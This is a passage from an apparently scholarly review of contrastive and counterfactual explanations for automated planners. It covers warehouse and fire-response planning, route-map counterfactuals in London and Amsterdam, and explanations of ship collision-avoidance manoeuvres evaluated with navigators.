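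A single alternative plan cannot show which of its differences from the original plan were unavoidable. Krarup and colleagues contrast their method with that of Eifler and others, who derive properties that would hold if the foil were in the plan. One such answer would be "Any plan in which Tom loads pallet 2 takes at least 23 minutes", which would not depend on which plan the planner found.

Some questions do not fit the planner's vocabulary. The user and the planner must share the names of actions and objects, even if they disagree about what the actions do. A user might also ask why pallet 1 took so long to get from shelf 3 to shelf 6. That question is about the time between two actions, and the program's question types have no constraint for it. The user can approximate it with a series of narrower time limits, but has to work out which ones to set.

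### Was the first plan any good?

Planners for large problems often stop at a good plan without proving that it is the best. In the competition problems, random questions sometimes led to better plans than the original. On one depot problem, the original plan took 256 time units, but when a question required one action to be replaced, the new plan took 171. Adding a constraint cannot improve the best possible plan, so the original must have been far from optimal. In such cases, the answer to "Why A rather than B?" is that the planner had not found the plan with B, and the operator gets a better plan by asking.

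The result is harder to interpret when the new plan looks worse than the original. On one crew-scheduling problem, substituting the user's action raised the plan's duration from 2,880 to 5,421. The action may really add that much time, or the planner may have searched badly after the change. The comparison doesn't show which, so an operator who trusts it may reject a good idea.

The same doubt arises when the planner finds no plan. Sarwar (2025), in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, applies the method of re-modelling and re-planning to systems that mix discrete choices with continuous quantities. No algorithm can decide in every case whether such a system has a plan, so a failed search might mean only that the planner stopped too early. Sarwar adds a separate analysis that tries to prove, within set bounds, that there is no plan. An operator should know which result applies, because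 "your alternative is impossible" is a much stronger claim than "the planner did not find it in three minutes".

### Explaining the difference

Even a reliable comparison shows the user what the foil would lead to, but not why. Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2024) address this in *Explaining Plan Quality Differences* by removing details from both problems until the gap between the two solutions is as small as possible. The details they had to remove help explain the gap.

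In the warehouse example, suppose the robots could share a shelf. Jerry would no longer have to wait at shelf 5 and would deliver pallet 1 by minute 12.5. Tom would still deliver pallet 2 by minute 20.5, so the plan in which he loads pallet 2 would take 20.5 minutes instead of 23.5. The rule of one robot per shelf therefore accounts for 3 of the 3.5 extra minutes. "Tom and Jerry would get in each other's way" is a better answer than two lists of actions. *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans* (Krarup, Coles and colleagues, 2026), a later study, found that people also leave out details when they explain why one plan is better than another.

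### Correcting the user's picture of the task

The user's question often comes from a mistake about the task. The user who wanted Tom to load pallet 2 at minute 3 may not have known that a loaded robot cannot prepare a shelf. Telling them this rule would resolve their question faster than reporting that no such plan exists.

Model reconciliation, which Chakraborti and colleagues proposed in 2017, explains a plan by comparing the planner's model of the task with the user's. It searches for the smallest set of corrections to the user's model that would make the planner's plan the best one in that model too. Model restriction, by contrast, adds a temporary constraint to the planner's model and does not represent the user's.

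*RADAR-X* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2022) adapts reconciliation to foils. The program extends RADAR, the system from the Tempe fire example. The commander can enter a foil as an ordered list of actions, and the program looks for the smallest correction that shows the foil to be impossible. In the paper's example, the commander wants to send small engines, send big engines, post on social media and then address the media. The planner's model doesn't allow the commander to send both kinds of engine. It also doesn't allow an address after a post, because the media will pick up the news from the post.

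Either rule alone invalidates the foil, so RADAR-X reports only the one about the media. This keeps the explanation short, but the commander may still believe that both kinds of engine can be sent out together.

Valmeekam and colleagues tested how people respond to short and full explanations. In their study, 35 students chose a plan for a simple delivery task, and the system then suggested a different one. The system's plan looked invalid because the researchers had withheld two facts about the task. Of the 32 students who wanted an explanation, 12 asked why the system had not suggested their plan, and 20 asked why it had chosen its plan over all others. This preference for a specific foil is much weaker than the 90% in Krarup and colleagues' study might suggest, though the students had no stake in the outcome.

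Students who asked about all other plans received both missing facts at once, and 42% of them accepted the system's plan. Those who asked about their own plan received one fact and could then request the other. Of the students who received the facts one at a time, 83% accepted. This may be because information is easier to absorb in pieces, but the students chose their own groups, so the groups may have differed from the start. The 42% figure is also doubtful, because 42% of 20 people is not a whole number.

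Reconciliation requires a model of the user's beliefs. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls this unrealistic for assistive robots, because users would have to spell out their whole picture of the situation. It instead uses a large language model to predict the relevant difference between the user's beliefs and the program's model from the user's question. Many versions of reconciliation also aim to show that the plan is optimal. Krarup and colleagues consider this a poor fit for problems with time and numbers, where finding the best plan may be infeasible.

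A more serious difficulty is that the method treats the planner's model as the right one and corrects only the dispatcher's. In the case of the reopened hill road, reconciliation would "correct" a dispatcher whose information is more accurate than the planner's map. It would at least identify the disputed fact, so a confident dispatcher could object, though a less confident one might give in.

### Using the foil to suggest a better plan

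RADAR-X also treats the foil as evidence of what the user wants. A commander who lists big engines and a social-media post probably cares about both, even if no plan can include everything on the list. The program can use this information in three ways.

The system can look for the feasible plan closest to the foil. It lets the planner discard actions from the foil but adds a large penalty for each one, so the planner keeps as many as possible. In the fire example, the planner kept the small engines and the media address, but it had no information about whether the commander cared more about the two actions it dropped.

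The program can instead show the commander each conflict, such as small engines against big engines, and ask which action to give up. Or it can find the largest feasible combinations of the commander's actions and let the commander choose one. Both options let the commander set the priorities, but the number of combinations to check grows rapidly with the length of the foil. For this foil of four actions, either search took about 30 seconds, and the explanation took 51 seconds. Valmeekam and colleagues consider such delays acceptable where people deliberate over the decision anyway.

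The student experiment tested only the explanations, so it is unknown whether these suggestions lead people to plans they prefer. According to Krarup and colleagues, users sometimes name a foil just to see what would happen. A program that treats every foil as a preference could therefore move the plan away from what the user wants.

### Changing the problem instead of the plan

Sometimes no acceptable plan exists, and the user needs to know what would have to be different. For this case, *Counterfactual Scenarios for Automated Planning* (Gigante, Leofante and Micheli, 2025) defines an explanation as the smallest change to the planning problem that produces plans with a property the user wants.

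In their example, a driver must deliver meat to a butcher and coffee to a coffee shop. The goods and the truck are at the depot, but the driver is at the coffee shop and cannot walk to the depot. No plan exists, so there is no fact to contrast with a foil. The problem becomes solvable if the driver starts at the depot. If the user wants the truck to visit the coffee shop before the butcher, there is no road in that direction, so the suggested change relaxes the condition that the truck needs one. In practice, somebody would have to build the road. Gigante and colleagues therefore let users add plausibility constraints to exclude changes that nobody could make or that are absurd, such as putting a truck in two places at once.

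An existential scenario changes the planning problem so that at least one plan has the desired property. A universal scenario changes it so that at least one plan exists and every plan has the property. For example, if a truck must always return to the depot, the user can add this to the goal.

Neither definition quite answers the van dispatcher's question of what would have to change for the planner to choose the ring road. A plan using the ring road already exists, so the existential scenario requires no change, yet the planner still chooses the bridge. The universal scenario would have to rule out every other route, for instance by closing the bridge, although a toll above €5 would be enough. Both definitions deal with which plans are possible and ignore their costs. The dispatcher needs the smallest change to the road map or its costs that would make the planner choose the ring road.

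The paper's main results concern how hard such scenarios are to find. Gigante and colleagues consider changes to the starting situation, the goal and the conditions of actions, each in an existential and a universal version. Five of these six problems are PSPACE-complete, which makes them as hard as deciding whether a plan exists. For the sixth, in which changes to the conditions of actions must make every plan comply, they prove only a much higher upper bound on its difficulty.

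The search can take longer than planning, even though both problems are in the same complexity class. For changes to the starting situation, the proof by Gigante and colleagues uses a procedure that tests every situation differing from the original in at most K facts. This needs little memory but can take a very long time. With 100 facts and K = 3, there are 166,750 altered situations to test, and each test can be as hard as planning. Gigante and colleagues leave efficient algorithms to future work.

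## Road routes: what would have to change for the user's route to win

Researchers can compute the smallest change to a road map that would make the planner choose the van dispatcher's ring road. They leave the planner unconstrained and alter the map until the foil is the best route, whereas Krarup and colleagues forced the planner to use the foil.

A driver might ask why path A is the fastest rather than path B, which the driver draws on the map, or why the fastest path does not go through a place W that the driver picks. *Towards Explainable Road Navigation Systems* (Alsheeb and Brandão, 2023) answers both questions with a short list of facts about the roads, such as a closure or a one-way street, without which path B would have been the fastest or the fastest path would have gone through W.

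### Making one route the shortest

A route planner takes the travel time of each road and looks for the fastest route. The inverse shortest path problem is to find the smallest changes to the real travel times that would make a given route the fastest.

Let wₑ be the present travel time of road e and w′ₑ its changed travel time. Each junction v also gets a number dᵥ, which works like a clock reading on arrival there. The problem is then to minimise

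Σ |w′ₑ − wₑ|, summed over all roads,

subject to three conditions:

- dᵥ − dᵤ = w′ₑ for every road e from u to v on the user's route
- dᵥ − dᵤ ≤ w′ₑ for every other road e from u to v
- w′ₑ ≥ 0 for every road

This works because the differences dᵥ − dᵤ along any route from the start to the goal add up to the goal's number minus the start's, as the numbers for the junctions in between cancel out. The user's route takes exactly that long and every other route takes at least that long, so no route is faster than the user's. The problem is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly and usually fast.

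### Why other routes matter

Suppose route A takes 20 minutes, route C takes 22 and the user's route B takes 24. If B includes a road that no other route uses, cutting the travel time on that road by 4 minutes makes B as fast as A.

Now suppose that C uses the same road. The cut brings B down to 20 minutes but C down to 18, so the planner switches from A to C. No cut on that road can make B the fastest, because any cut shortens both routes equally and C stays 2 minutes ahead. If the explanation had compared only A and B, the user would have been wrongly told that B would win without the delay on that road.

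A solver therefore has to check B against every other route, and a city has far too many routes to list. Using junction numbers avoids listing them, because it takes only one condition per road. *Counterfactual Routing Using Integer Programming with Constraint Generation* (Vos and Lutz, 2026) instead uses one constraint per competing route, but adds each constraint only when the solver needs it. If B shares one road with C and has another to itself, the method could run as follows.

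| Competing routes listed so far | Smallest change that beats them | Fastest route on the changed map |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | A, 20 minutes |
| A | 4 minutes off the road B shares with C | C, 18 minutes |
| A and C | 4 minutes off the road only B uses | B, 20 minutes, level with A |

After each proposal, an ordinary route search on the changed map either returns B, which ends the process, or finds a faster route to add to the list. A longer list can only make the necessary change larger. The first proposal to survive the search is therefore the smallest change overall, even though the solver has looked at only a few of the possible routes. (Vos and Lutz's program also requires B to win by a small margin, which the table ignores.)

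### Closed roads and one-way streets in London

Few drivers could use an explanation that a street would need to be 90 seconds faster, so Alsheeb and Brandão restrict the changes to facts that a driver would recognise. Their program can open or close a road, allow or forbid travel in one direction, remove congestion, or raise a speed limit to 70 miles per hour, the British maximum. It minimises the number of these changes rather than the number of minutes changed. The program treats a road as congested if its traffic moves at less than three quarters of the speed limit. It can remove congestion only from congested roads and raise the limit only on the others. Because each change is a yes-or-no choice, the problem is a mixed-integer program, which is generally harder to solve than a linear one.

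They tried the program on the streets within a kilometre of a King's College London building, using traffic data from 1:30 one morning in July 2022. In one case, the recommended route made a long detour instead of going straight. The program's explanation was that Endell Street was closed and part of Long Acre was one-way. In another case, the fastest route would have passed through the chosen place if Gray's Inn Road had not had a 20 mph limit.

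Questions about a place W are harder than questions about a route, because many routes pass through W and any of them would satisfy the driver. The simple approach is to join the fastest route from the start to W with the fastest route from W to the goal, and explain why the planner did not choose the result. But a slower route through W may need fewer changes. In one example the joined route needed 11 changes, all to one-way streets. Alsheeb and Brandão's method starts from the joined route and generates others by blocking randomly chosen roads. It solves the inverse problem for each route and keeps the shortest explanation. After 20 seconds it had found an explanation with four changes.

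The simple approach solved 71 of 100 problems that this method solved within five minutes. This method solved all 100 problems in a second set that the simple approach could solve, as expected, because it begins by running the simple approach. Both sets contain only problems that one of the methods had already solved, so the results do not measure how often a driver with an arbitrary question would get an answer.

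Alsheeb and Brandão did not test the explanations with drivers. They call for studies of whether such explanations improve people's knowledge of the map, and whether that leads to better decisions without the system or to greater dependence on it.

### A competition for wheelchair routes

A route that suits most pedestrians may be impassable in a wheelchair. PEER (2025), a European research project, ran a Counterfactual Routing Competition on this problem at IJCAI 2025, an international AI conference. The organisers included staff of the municipality of Amsterdam, which supplied the maps. For these maps, the municipality had estimated obstacles and pavement widths from three-dimensional scans and identified suitable crossings in satellite images.

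Each case consisted of a map, a start and destination, a profile of the wheelchair user, and a foil, which was the route the user had expected to be best. Entrants had to produce a counterfactual map, as similar as possible to the real one, on which the foil would be the best route. In the organisers' example, the user's shorter route would have been best if one stretch had been slightly wider.

The user's profile sets a minimum pavement width and a maximum kerb height, and the planner discards every stretch that violates either. It then finds the route with the lowest weighted length. Vos and Lutz give typical weights of 1.4 for a crossing and 0.6 for the user's preferred type of path, so a 10-metre crossing counts as 14 metres and 100 metres of preferred path count as 60.

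The competition's *rules and guidelines* allowed three kinds of change to a stretch of path. Entrants could set its width between 0.6 and 2 metres, set its kerb height between 0 and 20 centimetres, or switch its type between footpath and cycle path. The aim was to use as few changes as possible. The winning route on the changed map did not have to match the foil exactly, but the difference between the two could not exceed 0.05 on this measure:

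difference = 1 − 2 × (length the routes share) ÷ (sum of their lengths)

Two routes of 1,000 metres that share 950 metres differ by exactly 0.05. The organisers tested the programs on cases the entrants had not seen, with a limit of five minutes per case.

Vos and Lutz came fourth for solution quality, but their program was the fastest on every test case, averaging 9.0 seconds against 118.8 for the next-fastest entry. On the 25 practice cases it took at most eight seconds. In 21 of them it added fewer than 500 competing routes before proving its answer optimal, though one case required 10,832. Vos and Lutz attribute the short run times to foils that were not much worse than the best route. They expect a much worse foil to take substantially longer, so a user who proposes an unrealistic route might wait longest for an explanation.

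Their ranking may have suffered because their program requires the exact foil and does not use the 0.05 allowance. A near-identical route may need fewer changes, and they suggest searching all the routes within the allowance in future. *Explainable Routing via Minimal Counterfactual Edits* (Chen, You and Luo, 2026) uses a two-stage heuristic search. Such searches can find small changes but generally cannot prove that no smaller ones exist.

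The allowance has a drawback for the user, because the 50 metres on which two routes differ could be the stretch the user asked about. If the winning route on a counterfactual map goes around a narrow bridge, the map would still count as a valid solution, and the explanation would not mention the bridge.

### Off the road

*Why Did My Robot Choose This Path?* (2024) applies inverse optimisation to off-road vehicles, whose routes don't depend on speed limits or one-way signs. As on the road, the aim is to explain why the planner chose its path instead of the one the user expected. The explanations are based on terrain, environmental conditions and the robot's capabilities, and cite factors such as changes in elevation and obstacles. A short user study found that they helped people understand how the system plans.

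A route may also become passable if the robot's limits change, a possibility the London program does not cover. Suppose a vehicle can climb slopes of up to 20 degrees and the user's track includes one of 24 degrees. The track would become passable if the slope were 4 degrees gentler, or if the vehicle could climb 4 degrees more. The two changes are the same size, but nobody is going to regrade the hillside, whereas the operator may have another vehicle that can climb it.

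In *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning*, Brandão, Canal and colleagues sort explanations partly by what would have to change, such as the surroundings, the robot's design, the constraints on the task or the planner's settings. Each kind suits a different audience. For instance, mechanical engineers can change a robot's design, and software developers can change the planner's settings.

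They also address a problem that is likely to be common off-road, where users have no streets to trace. A path drawn by hand may be impossible for a trivial reason, such as clipping a boulder, and explaining that the robot can't drive through the boulder would not answer what the user meant to ask. Their prototype looks for a feasible path close to the drawn one, using the planner's usual cost plus a penalty for distance from the drawing. It then asks whether the user meant this path, and compares its cost with that of the original plan. In a simulated example, a robot had to grasp a handle, and the user asked why it did not approach from the front. The movement as drawn made the robot hit an object behind it. The program found a similar movement without the collision and reported that the original plan still had a lower cost.

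### Is the smallest change the most informative?

Small explanations are easier to take in, and looking for the smallest can also lead to the real cause. *Why is My Route Different Today?* (Schild, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2025) shows this by asking which delays are enough to account for a recommended route, a related question that needs no foil. The method starts from a map without traffic and puts back as little delay as it can until the recommended route is the fastest. The paper's example is a driver who gets an odd route because of a street fair 20 blocks away, ignores the recommendation, and ends up on a complicated drive around the fair.

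In a simplified version of one of their examples, the recommended road takes 100 minutes. The alternative is to take one of ten parallel roads and then a bridge. Each parallel road takes 49 minutes without traffic and 51 with it, and so does the bridge. Without traffic, the alternative would take 98 minutes and win. Either the delays on all ten parallel roads or the delay on the bridge alone would explain why it doesn't win. The bridge alone is clearly the better explanation, because it is smaller and everyone on the alternative route has to cross the bridge. Similarly, in a real case from Seattle, the method explains a long route along the I-90 motorway by traffic on the Route 520 bridge.

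Finding the fewest road segments that would have to be delayed for the user's route to win is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. Schild and colleagues therefore solve a linear program that allows partial delays. In Seattle, this took 50 milliseconds per query on a map reduced to the relevant roads. In simulations that slowed down one route after another, the explanation typically contained about a tenth as many segments as the slowed routes. Schild and colleagues did not test whether people found the explanations helpful.

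But the smallest change can also tell the driver little about what is wrong with their own route, because closing a good road can be an efficient way to eliminate competing routes. The four-change explanation from London began with the fact that the Strand, a major street, was open to traffic. The driver's chosen place would have been on the fastest route if the Strand had been closed and two other streets had not been one-way. Alsheeb and Brandão's program cannot close the recommended route itself, which rules out the crudest explanations of this kind. The competition also allowed changes that made other routes worse, such as narrowing a pavement until a wheelchair could not pass.

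A program could allow only improvements to the user's own route. The explanations would then be about that route, though some would be longer. Sometimes no explanation would exist, for example when the only road that could improve is also part of C.

### Several changes of the same size

In the three-route example, suppose again that B has one road in common with C and another to itself, and that A shares no roads with either. Cutting 4 minutes from B's own road brings it level with A. Cutting 2 minutes from each of B's two roads also does this, and leaves all three routes at 20 minutes. Taking 2 minutes off B's own road and adding 2 minutes to A leaves all three at 22. Each option changes the map by 4 minutes in total, so a program that prints whichever it finds first presents an arbitrary choice as the reason B lost.

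Counting roads instead of minutes would favour the first option, since it changes only one road. The program could also show several options and let the user pick a realistic one, or report what the options have in common. Every 4-minute solution in this example takes at least 2 minutes off the road that only B uses, so the user most needs to know about that road.

The same thing happens outside route planning. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems*, Engelhardt, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) study decisions made in whole units, such as which items to select. In one example, a program must choose from ten items the cheapest set that reaches a required weight, and it picks items 1, 2 and 7. The smallest change that brings in item 5 is to reduce the weights of the chosen items by 44 units in total, and the results include two ways of dividing up that reduction. Both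 leave item 5 unchanged and push the original selection just below the required weight, so the program chooses a different selection that happens to include item 5.

After a cut of exactly 4 minutes, routes A and B tie at 20 minutes, and the planner may still return A. Engelhardt and colleagues call a change a weak counterfactual if it makes the desired solution one of the best, and a strong counterfactual if every best solution then has the desired property. If travel times are in whole minutes, a strong counterfactual for B needs a cut of 5 minutes. An operator who intends to act on an explanation should know whether it is weak or strong.

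Sometimes the user's route B is already as good as the planner's, so the answer to "why not B?" is that the two are tied. Engelhardt and colleagues took 44 benchmark routing problems and looked for a weak counterfactual, the smallest change after which at least one best route would avoid a particular location. They found one for 22 of the problems, and five of these needed no change because an equally good route already avoided the location.

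Such calculations are much harder for integer optimization problems in general than for routes where only travel times can change. Even if only one constraint can change, deciding whether any counterfactual exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder than NP-complete. On selection problems with up to 40 items, the search could take hours, and 42 of 960 cases remained unresolved after ten hours.

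### Who can make the change

Knowing that Endell Street is closed helps a driver accept the detour or notice that the map is wrong, but the driver cannot reopen the street to get the preferred route. An authority that sets tolls may be able to act on the same kind of explanation. In an example from Engelhardt and colleagues, somebody wants to keep traffic out of a city centre, and drivers can spend at most 8 units on tolls. If the authority lowers one toll elsewhere by a single unit, drivers can afford a route of length 9, which replaces the route of length 12 through the centre.

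Entrants in the wheelchair competition could alter the pavements but not the user's profile, which the organisers assumed to be correct. This ruled out the changes that users could make most easily. Suppose a kerb on the foil is 6 centimetres high and the profile allows 5. "Your route would be best if this kerb were a centimetre lower" is useful to the municipality, but the wheelchair user, who may have a companion that day, could act on "Your route would be best if you accepted a 6-centimetre kerb". The drone operator had a similar choice between correcting the risk value for the pass and changing how heavily risk counts.

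Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025), in *From Facts to Foils*, build this concern into a program that explains the behaviour of automated homes and offices. It gives priority to changes the user can make and excludes explanations with more than three changes. It ranks the rest by their number of changes, how recently the relevant conditions occurred, how many side effects the changes would have and how unusual the conditions are.

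Their own example shows that this is not enough. Alice walks into the living room in the evening, wanting it dark, and finds the lamp on. She can't change the time of day or the weather, so the program gives the explanation that the lamp would have been off if the room had been empty. Alice could leave, but then she would not be in the dark room she wanted. A route planner could make the same mistake by suggesting that the driver start from somewhere else. To avoid it, the program must account for what the user wants to keep as well as what they can change.

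Trapp and colleagues also showed 17 people six puzzling scenes, each with a counterfactual explanation and a plain causal one. They tended to prefer the counterfactual when it suggested something they could do and they wanted to change the situation. Under time pressure they preferred the causal explanation. They also found the causal explanation's language clearer, rating it 4.24 on average against 2.94, but rated the content of the two about equally. The participants were personal contacts of the researchers and were looking at slides, so the findings may not carry over to people who are driving.

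Alsheeb and Brandão's program computes a counterfactual but words it as a cause, so the driver reads that the route is not the best because Endell Street is closed. This wording is quick to read at a junction. It works less well when the smallest change that would make the driver's route the best is to make another road worse. Few drivers would understand an explanation that their route is not the best because the Strand is open.

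## Ships: a proposed avoidance manoeuvre shown to a navigator

At sea, the obstacles are other vessels, which keep moving while a navigator reads an explanation and whose crews make their own decisions. An automated collision avoidance system predicts where those vessels will go and proposes a change of course or speed. The navigator supervising it has to decide in time whether to let the manoeuvre go ahead.

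In *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues describe a program they built to support this decision by comparing the proposed manoeuvre with two others. As in the drone example, the reasons come directly from the planner's cost function.

### Seven costs and two foils

The program works with a widely used type of planner that chooses from a set of simple manoeuvres. Each one is a constant offset from the autopilot's speed and course, such as 30 degrees to starboard (right) at the same speed. The planner simulates every manoeuvre along with the predicted movements of nearby vessels, adds up seven penalty scores for each, and picks the manoeuvre with the lowest total. The ship follows it for five seconds, and then the planner starts again.

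The seven costs include one each for the risk of collision, breaking the COLREGs (the international rules for preventing collisions at sea) and the transition between manoeuvres. Two more depend on the offset from the autopilot's speed and course, and the last two on any change from the ship's previous speed and course.

The first foil is the ship's original route. The second is an alternative with a characteristic that a navigator might ask about, such as a turn to port (left), a lower speed or a path closer to the original route. The program selects the best-scoring manoeuvre with that characteristic. Jose and colleagues picked the characteristic themselves for each encounter in their study.

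Krarup and colleagues had to rerun their planner for every foil. Here the planner has already scored all the candidate manoeuvres, so the program only needs to look up the results. The comparison is also more dependable, because the proposed manoeuvre is certain to have the best score in the set, whereas the planners used on the competition problems sometimes missed a better plan. However, a navigator can ask only about manoeuvres in the set.

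### From a cost to a reason

For each foil, the program keeps only the costs on which the proposed manoeuvre is better:

F_exp = {f ∈ F | f(S, τ*) < f(S, τ′)}

F is the set of seven costs, S the situation, τ* the proposed manoeuvre and τ′ the foil. Unless the two manoeuvres score the same on all seven costs, at least one cost qualifies, because otherwise the foil would have the lower total. The program selects the cost on which the proposed manoeuvre has the largest advantage.

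A navigator can't do much with "collision risk 14 rather than 20", so the program replaces the cost with a nautical measure. It expresses collision risk as the distance between the two vessels at their closest point of approach, a breach of the COLREGs as the number of the rule, and a deviation from the autopilot as the change in speed or course. The program inserts the measure into a ready-made sentence, which appears under the manoeuvres being compared and next to a map of the routes.

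### What the single reason leaves out

In this constructed example, another vessel approaches from starboard. The planner proposes a 40-degree turn to starboard, which takes the ship behind the other vessel. The navigator wonders about a 15-degree turn to port, which would take the ship ahead of the other vessel. The other four costs are the same for both turns, so the table omits them.

| Cost | Starboard turn | Port turn | Advantage of starboard turn |
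|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 14 | 20 | 6 |
| Breaking the rules | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Deviation from the autopilot's course | 16 | 6 | −10 |
| Total | 30 | 31 | 1 |

The starboard turn's largest advantage over the port turn is its lower collision risk, so the explanation might read: "The starboard turn passes 600 metres from the other vessel, compared with 450 metres for the port turn."

The explanation is true, but it omits the deciding factor, the 5-point penalty for breaking the rules by turning to port. The starboard turn gains 6 points on collision risk and loses 10 on course, so on those two factors alone the planner would have turned to port.

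The explanation could not have included the shorter detour either, because the definition excludes every criterion on which the foil is better. The navigator would read the same sentence if the port turn had no advantages and were 11 points worse overall, so the sentence doesn't show whether the decision was close.

A balanced comparison would include both the advantages and the drawback of the recommended turn: "The starboard turn passes 150 metres farther from the other vessel and follows the rules, but it goes 25 degrees further off course. It wins by 1 point." The program could add that the port turn would win if the penalty for breaking the rule were below 4. A navigator who had already agreed on the port turn with the other vessel by radio might think the full penalty too high, and would now know that it had decided the result.

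To avoid overloading the navigator, Jose and colleagues give only one reason for a manoeuvre, and a balanced comparison does take longer to read. One compromise is to list the proposed manoeuvre's advantages, largest first, until their total outweighs everything the foil does better. In this example, the explanation would need both the distance and the rule. If the port turn saved only 3 points on course, the distance alone would be enough.

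### Explaining a turn before it starts

The planner makes a new decision every five seconds, so it would normally have a manoeuvre to explain only when the ship was about to begin it. To give the navigator more time, the program simulates the ship and the other vessels five seconds ahead and runs the planner on the predicted situation. It repeats this until the planner first departs from the autopilot's course or speed, and then explains that manoeuvre. If the planner doesn't depart from either within a set time, the program stops, because predictions become less reliable further ahead.

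A minute's notice takes 12 of these steps. The study simulated an 8-metre boat with a top speed of 34 knots, at which it would cover about a kilometre in a minute.

The paper calls its method "post-hoc" because the program generates the explanation after the planner has found a solution. For the navigator it is still a pre-decision explanation, since the ship has not yet turned. If another vessel then departs from its predicted course, the planner may no longer choose the manoeuvre the navigator has just read about. The study avoided this problem because the other vessels moved in straight lines and the system knew their exact positions.

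### Four officers and four encounters

Four experienced mariners tried the program. All held, or had held, management-level deck officer certificates. Each watched videos of four simulated encounters on a ferry route in calm conditions, with one other vessel in two of the encounters and two other vessels in the rest. They could pause and rewind the videos. They then wrote down whether they accepted or declined the proposed manoeuvre.

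| Trial | Officers who accepted | Officers who declined |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | all four | none |
| 2 | all four | none |
| 3 | officer 4 | officers 1, 2 and 3 |
| 4 | officers 1, 3 and 4 | officer 2 |

In trial 3, two vessels were approaching head-on. Three officers declined the proposal because they wanted to communicate with those vessels and make a different manoeuvre, one that breaks a COLREG rule. The fourth officer accepted the proposal and said the comparison with the alternative had helped.

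The officers also answered six questions on a scale from 0 to 10. They generally rated the explanations as useful for supervising the system and understanding its reasoning, and liked having an alternative to compare. They were less sure that the explanations gave them enough information to accept or reject a manoeuvre. Their answers about reacting quickly suggested a higher workload.

The extra reading seems worthwhile only in some encounters. One officer paid little attention to the explanations in the first trial because the route on the map was clear enough. Another thought explanations could shorten reaction times when several ships were involved. Jose and colleagues suggest providing them on demand, which would also suit air traffic controllers, who tend to want less information when time is short. However, a navigator may not realise there is something to ask about, and the system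 would then need a way to determine when to interrupt.

Three of the four officers wanted to choose the alternative themselves. One officer thought slower speeds were a poor alternative to compare against, since navigators rarely slow down to avoid a collision unless they have to. Officers also suggested alternatives that differ in how closely, or how soon, the vessels would pass each other.

### The option the planner did not have

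The refusals in trial 3 don't suggest that the officers misunderstood the planner. The program could compare the proposal with a manoeuvre that broke the rule, but not with calling the other vessels first. The planner predicts how other vessels will move and works around that prediction, while a navigator with a radio can try to change what those vessels do.

The definition requires the foil to be one of the planner's candidates, each of which is a course and a speed. The program can therefore answer "Why not turn to port?" but not "Why not agree with them on a port turn first?", though its answer to the first question may seem to settle the second. If it reports that the port turn breaks a rule, an officer who was planning to make an agreement learns nothing new. The answer is still useful to an officer who recognises that the planner has not considered an agreement.

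Adding a "call the other vessel" option would be harder than adding another turn, because the planner would need to estimate how the other crew will respond. Jose and colleagues recommend further studies with systems that communicate and cooperate with other vessels. *Navigator Responses to Safety Challenges in Autonomous Maritime Systems*, a simulator study with seven experienced navigators, identifies a critical gap in knowledge about how navigators adapt when another vessel departs from established norms at close quarters.

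The officers also could not select the alternative on the screen; they could only approve the proposal or take control of the ship themselves. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025), in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, find that unsafe human actions in the supervision of autonomous ships occur mainly during handovers and emergencies. A button for choosing the alternative would avoid a handover when a navigator just prefers another of the planner's candidates.

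### What four officers cannot show

Nobody in the study watched the encounters without explanations, so the results don't show whether the explanations changed any decision. The researchers also did not score the decisions as right or wrong, so accepting 12 of 16 proposals could reflect good judgement or over-reliance.

The striking result in trial 3 is imprecise because the study had so few participants. If three officers out of four decline a proposal, the 95% confidence interval for the share of such officers who would decline it runs from about 19% to 99%. Jose and colleagues acknowledge that novelty may also have contributed to the favourable ratings. Because the officers could pause the video, the study could not test whether they would have time to use an explanation while another ship was closing in.

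The paper's conclusion that the study "demonstrated" the method to be effective is therefore too strong. The study gives good reasons to test the method further, and the officers' comments are more informative than their ratings.

### Does more information help navigators?

Other maritime experiments have tested transparency rather than contrastive explanations. They often measure situation awareness, which has three levels: perceiving what is nearby, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next.

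Van de Merwe's doctoral thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, began with a review of 17 earlier experiments in various fields. Van de Merwe then observed and interviewed 11 navigators to find out what information a supervisor needs, and developed displays in workshops with five. The displays added layers of information about the system's reasoning. In a controlled experiment with 34 navigators, transparency affected situation awareness and task performance but had no detectable effect on mental workload.

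This finding is more reassuring about workload than the four officers' comments, but the two studies tested different things. A layer that shows a predicted path can replace a mental calculation, whereas a sentence about why the system rejected another path is extra reading unless the navigator was already wondering about that path.

Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025), in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, tested several layers in a simulator with nautical students and licensed navigators. The layers used labels, diagrams and simulations to show different aspects of an operation. Participants preferred layers that helped them project what would happen next, which supports Jose and colleagues' decision to simulate ahead. But the layers did not improve awareness at every level, and the researchers noticed a tendency towards passive decision-making.

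Madsen's (2024) talk slides, *Human Centred Design in Autonomous Collision Avoidance*, list better performance with transparency layers and also mention refraining from intervention when necessary. A passive navigator and one who is justifiably holding back both leave the system alone, so an experiment has to include some manoeuvres that the navigator ought to stop in order to distinguish them.

### When the advice is wrong

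*Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) did include bad advice, though its participants were psychology students and their task was much simpler than real navigation. The students steered a ship on a computer screen while another approached from the right. An aid called Caskade advised them to turn left, turn right or stay on course. It gave equal weight to safety, efficiency and the collision rules, which favoured turning right to pass behind the other ship.

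In the first experiment, the researchers told 72 students about these three factors before they started. The students followed 82% of the correct advice to turn right and 61% of the correct advice to turn left. In an earlier study, with an aid that did not take the rules into account, participants followed 48% of the correct advice to turn left. Pharmer and colleagues argue that people are more willing to follow advice that goes against a rule if they know the aid takes the rule into account.

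The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The researchers changed the aid as well as the instructions, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Elsewhere in the paper, they put compliance with left-turn advice in the earlier study at 63%, perhaps for a different set of trials. If that is the right comparison, compliance did not increase.

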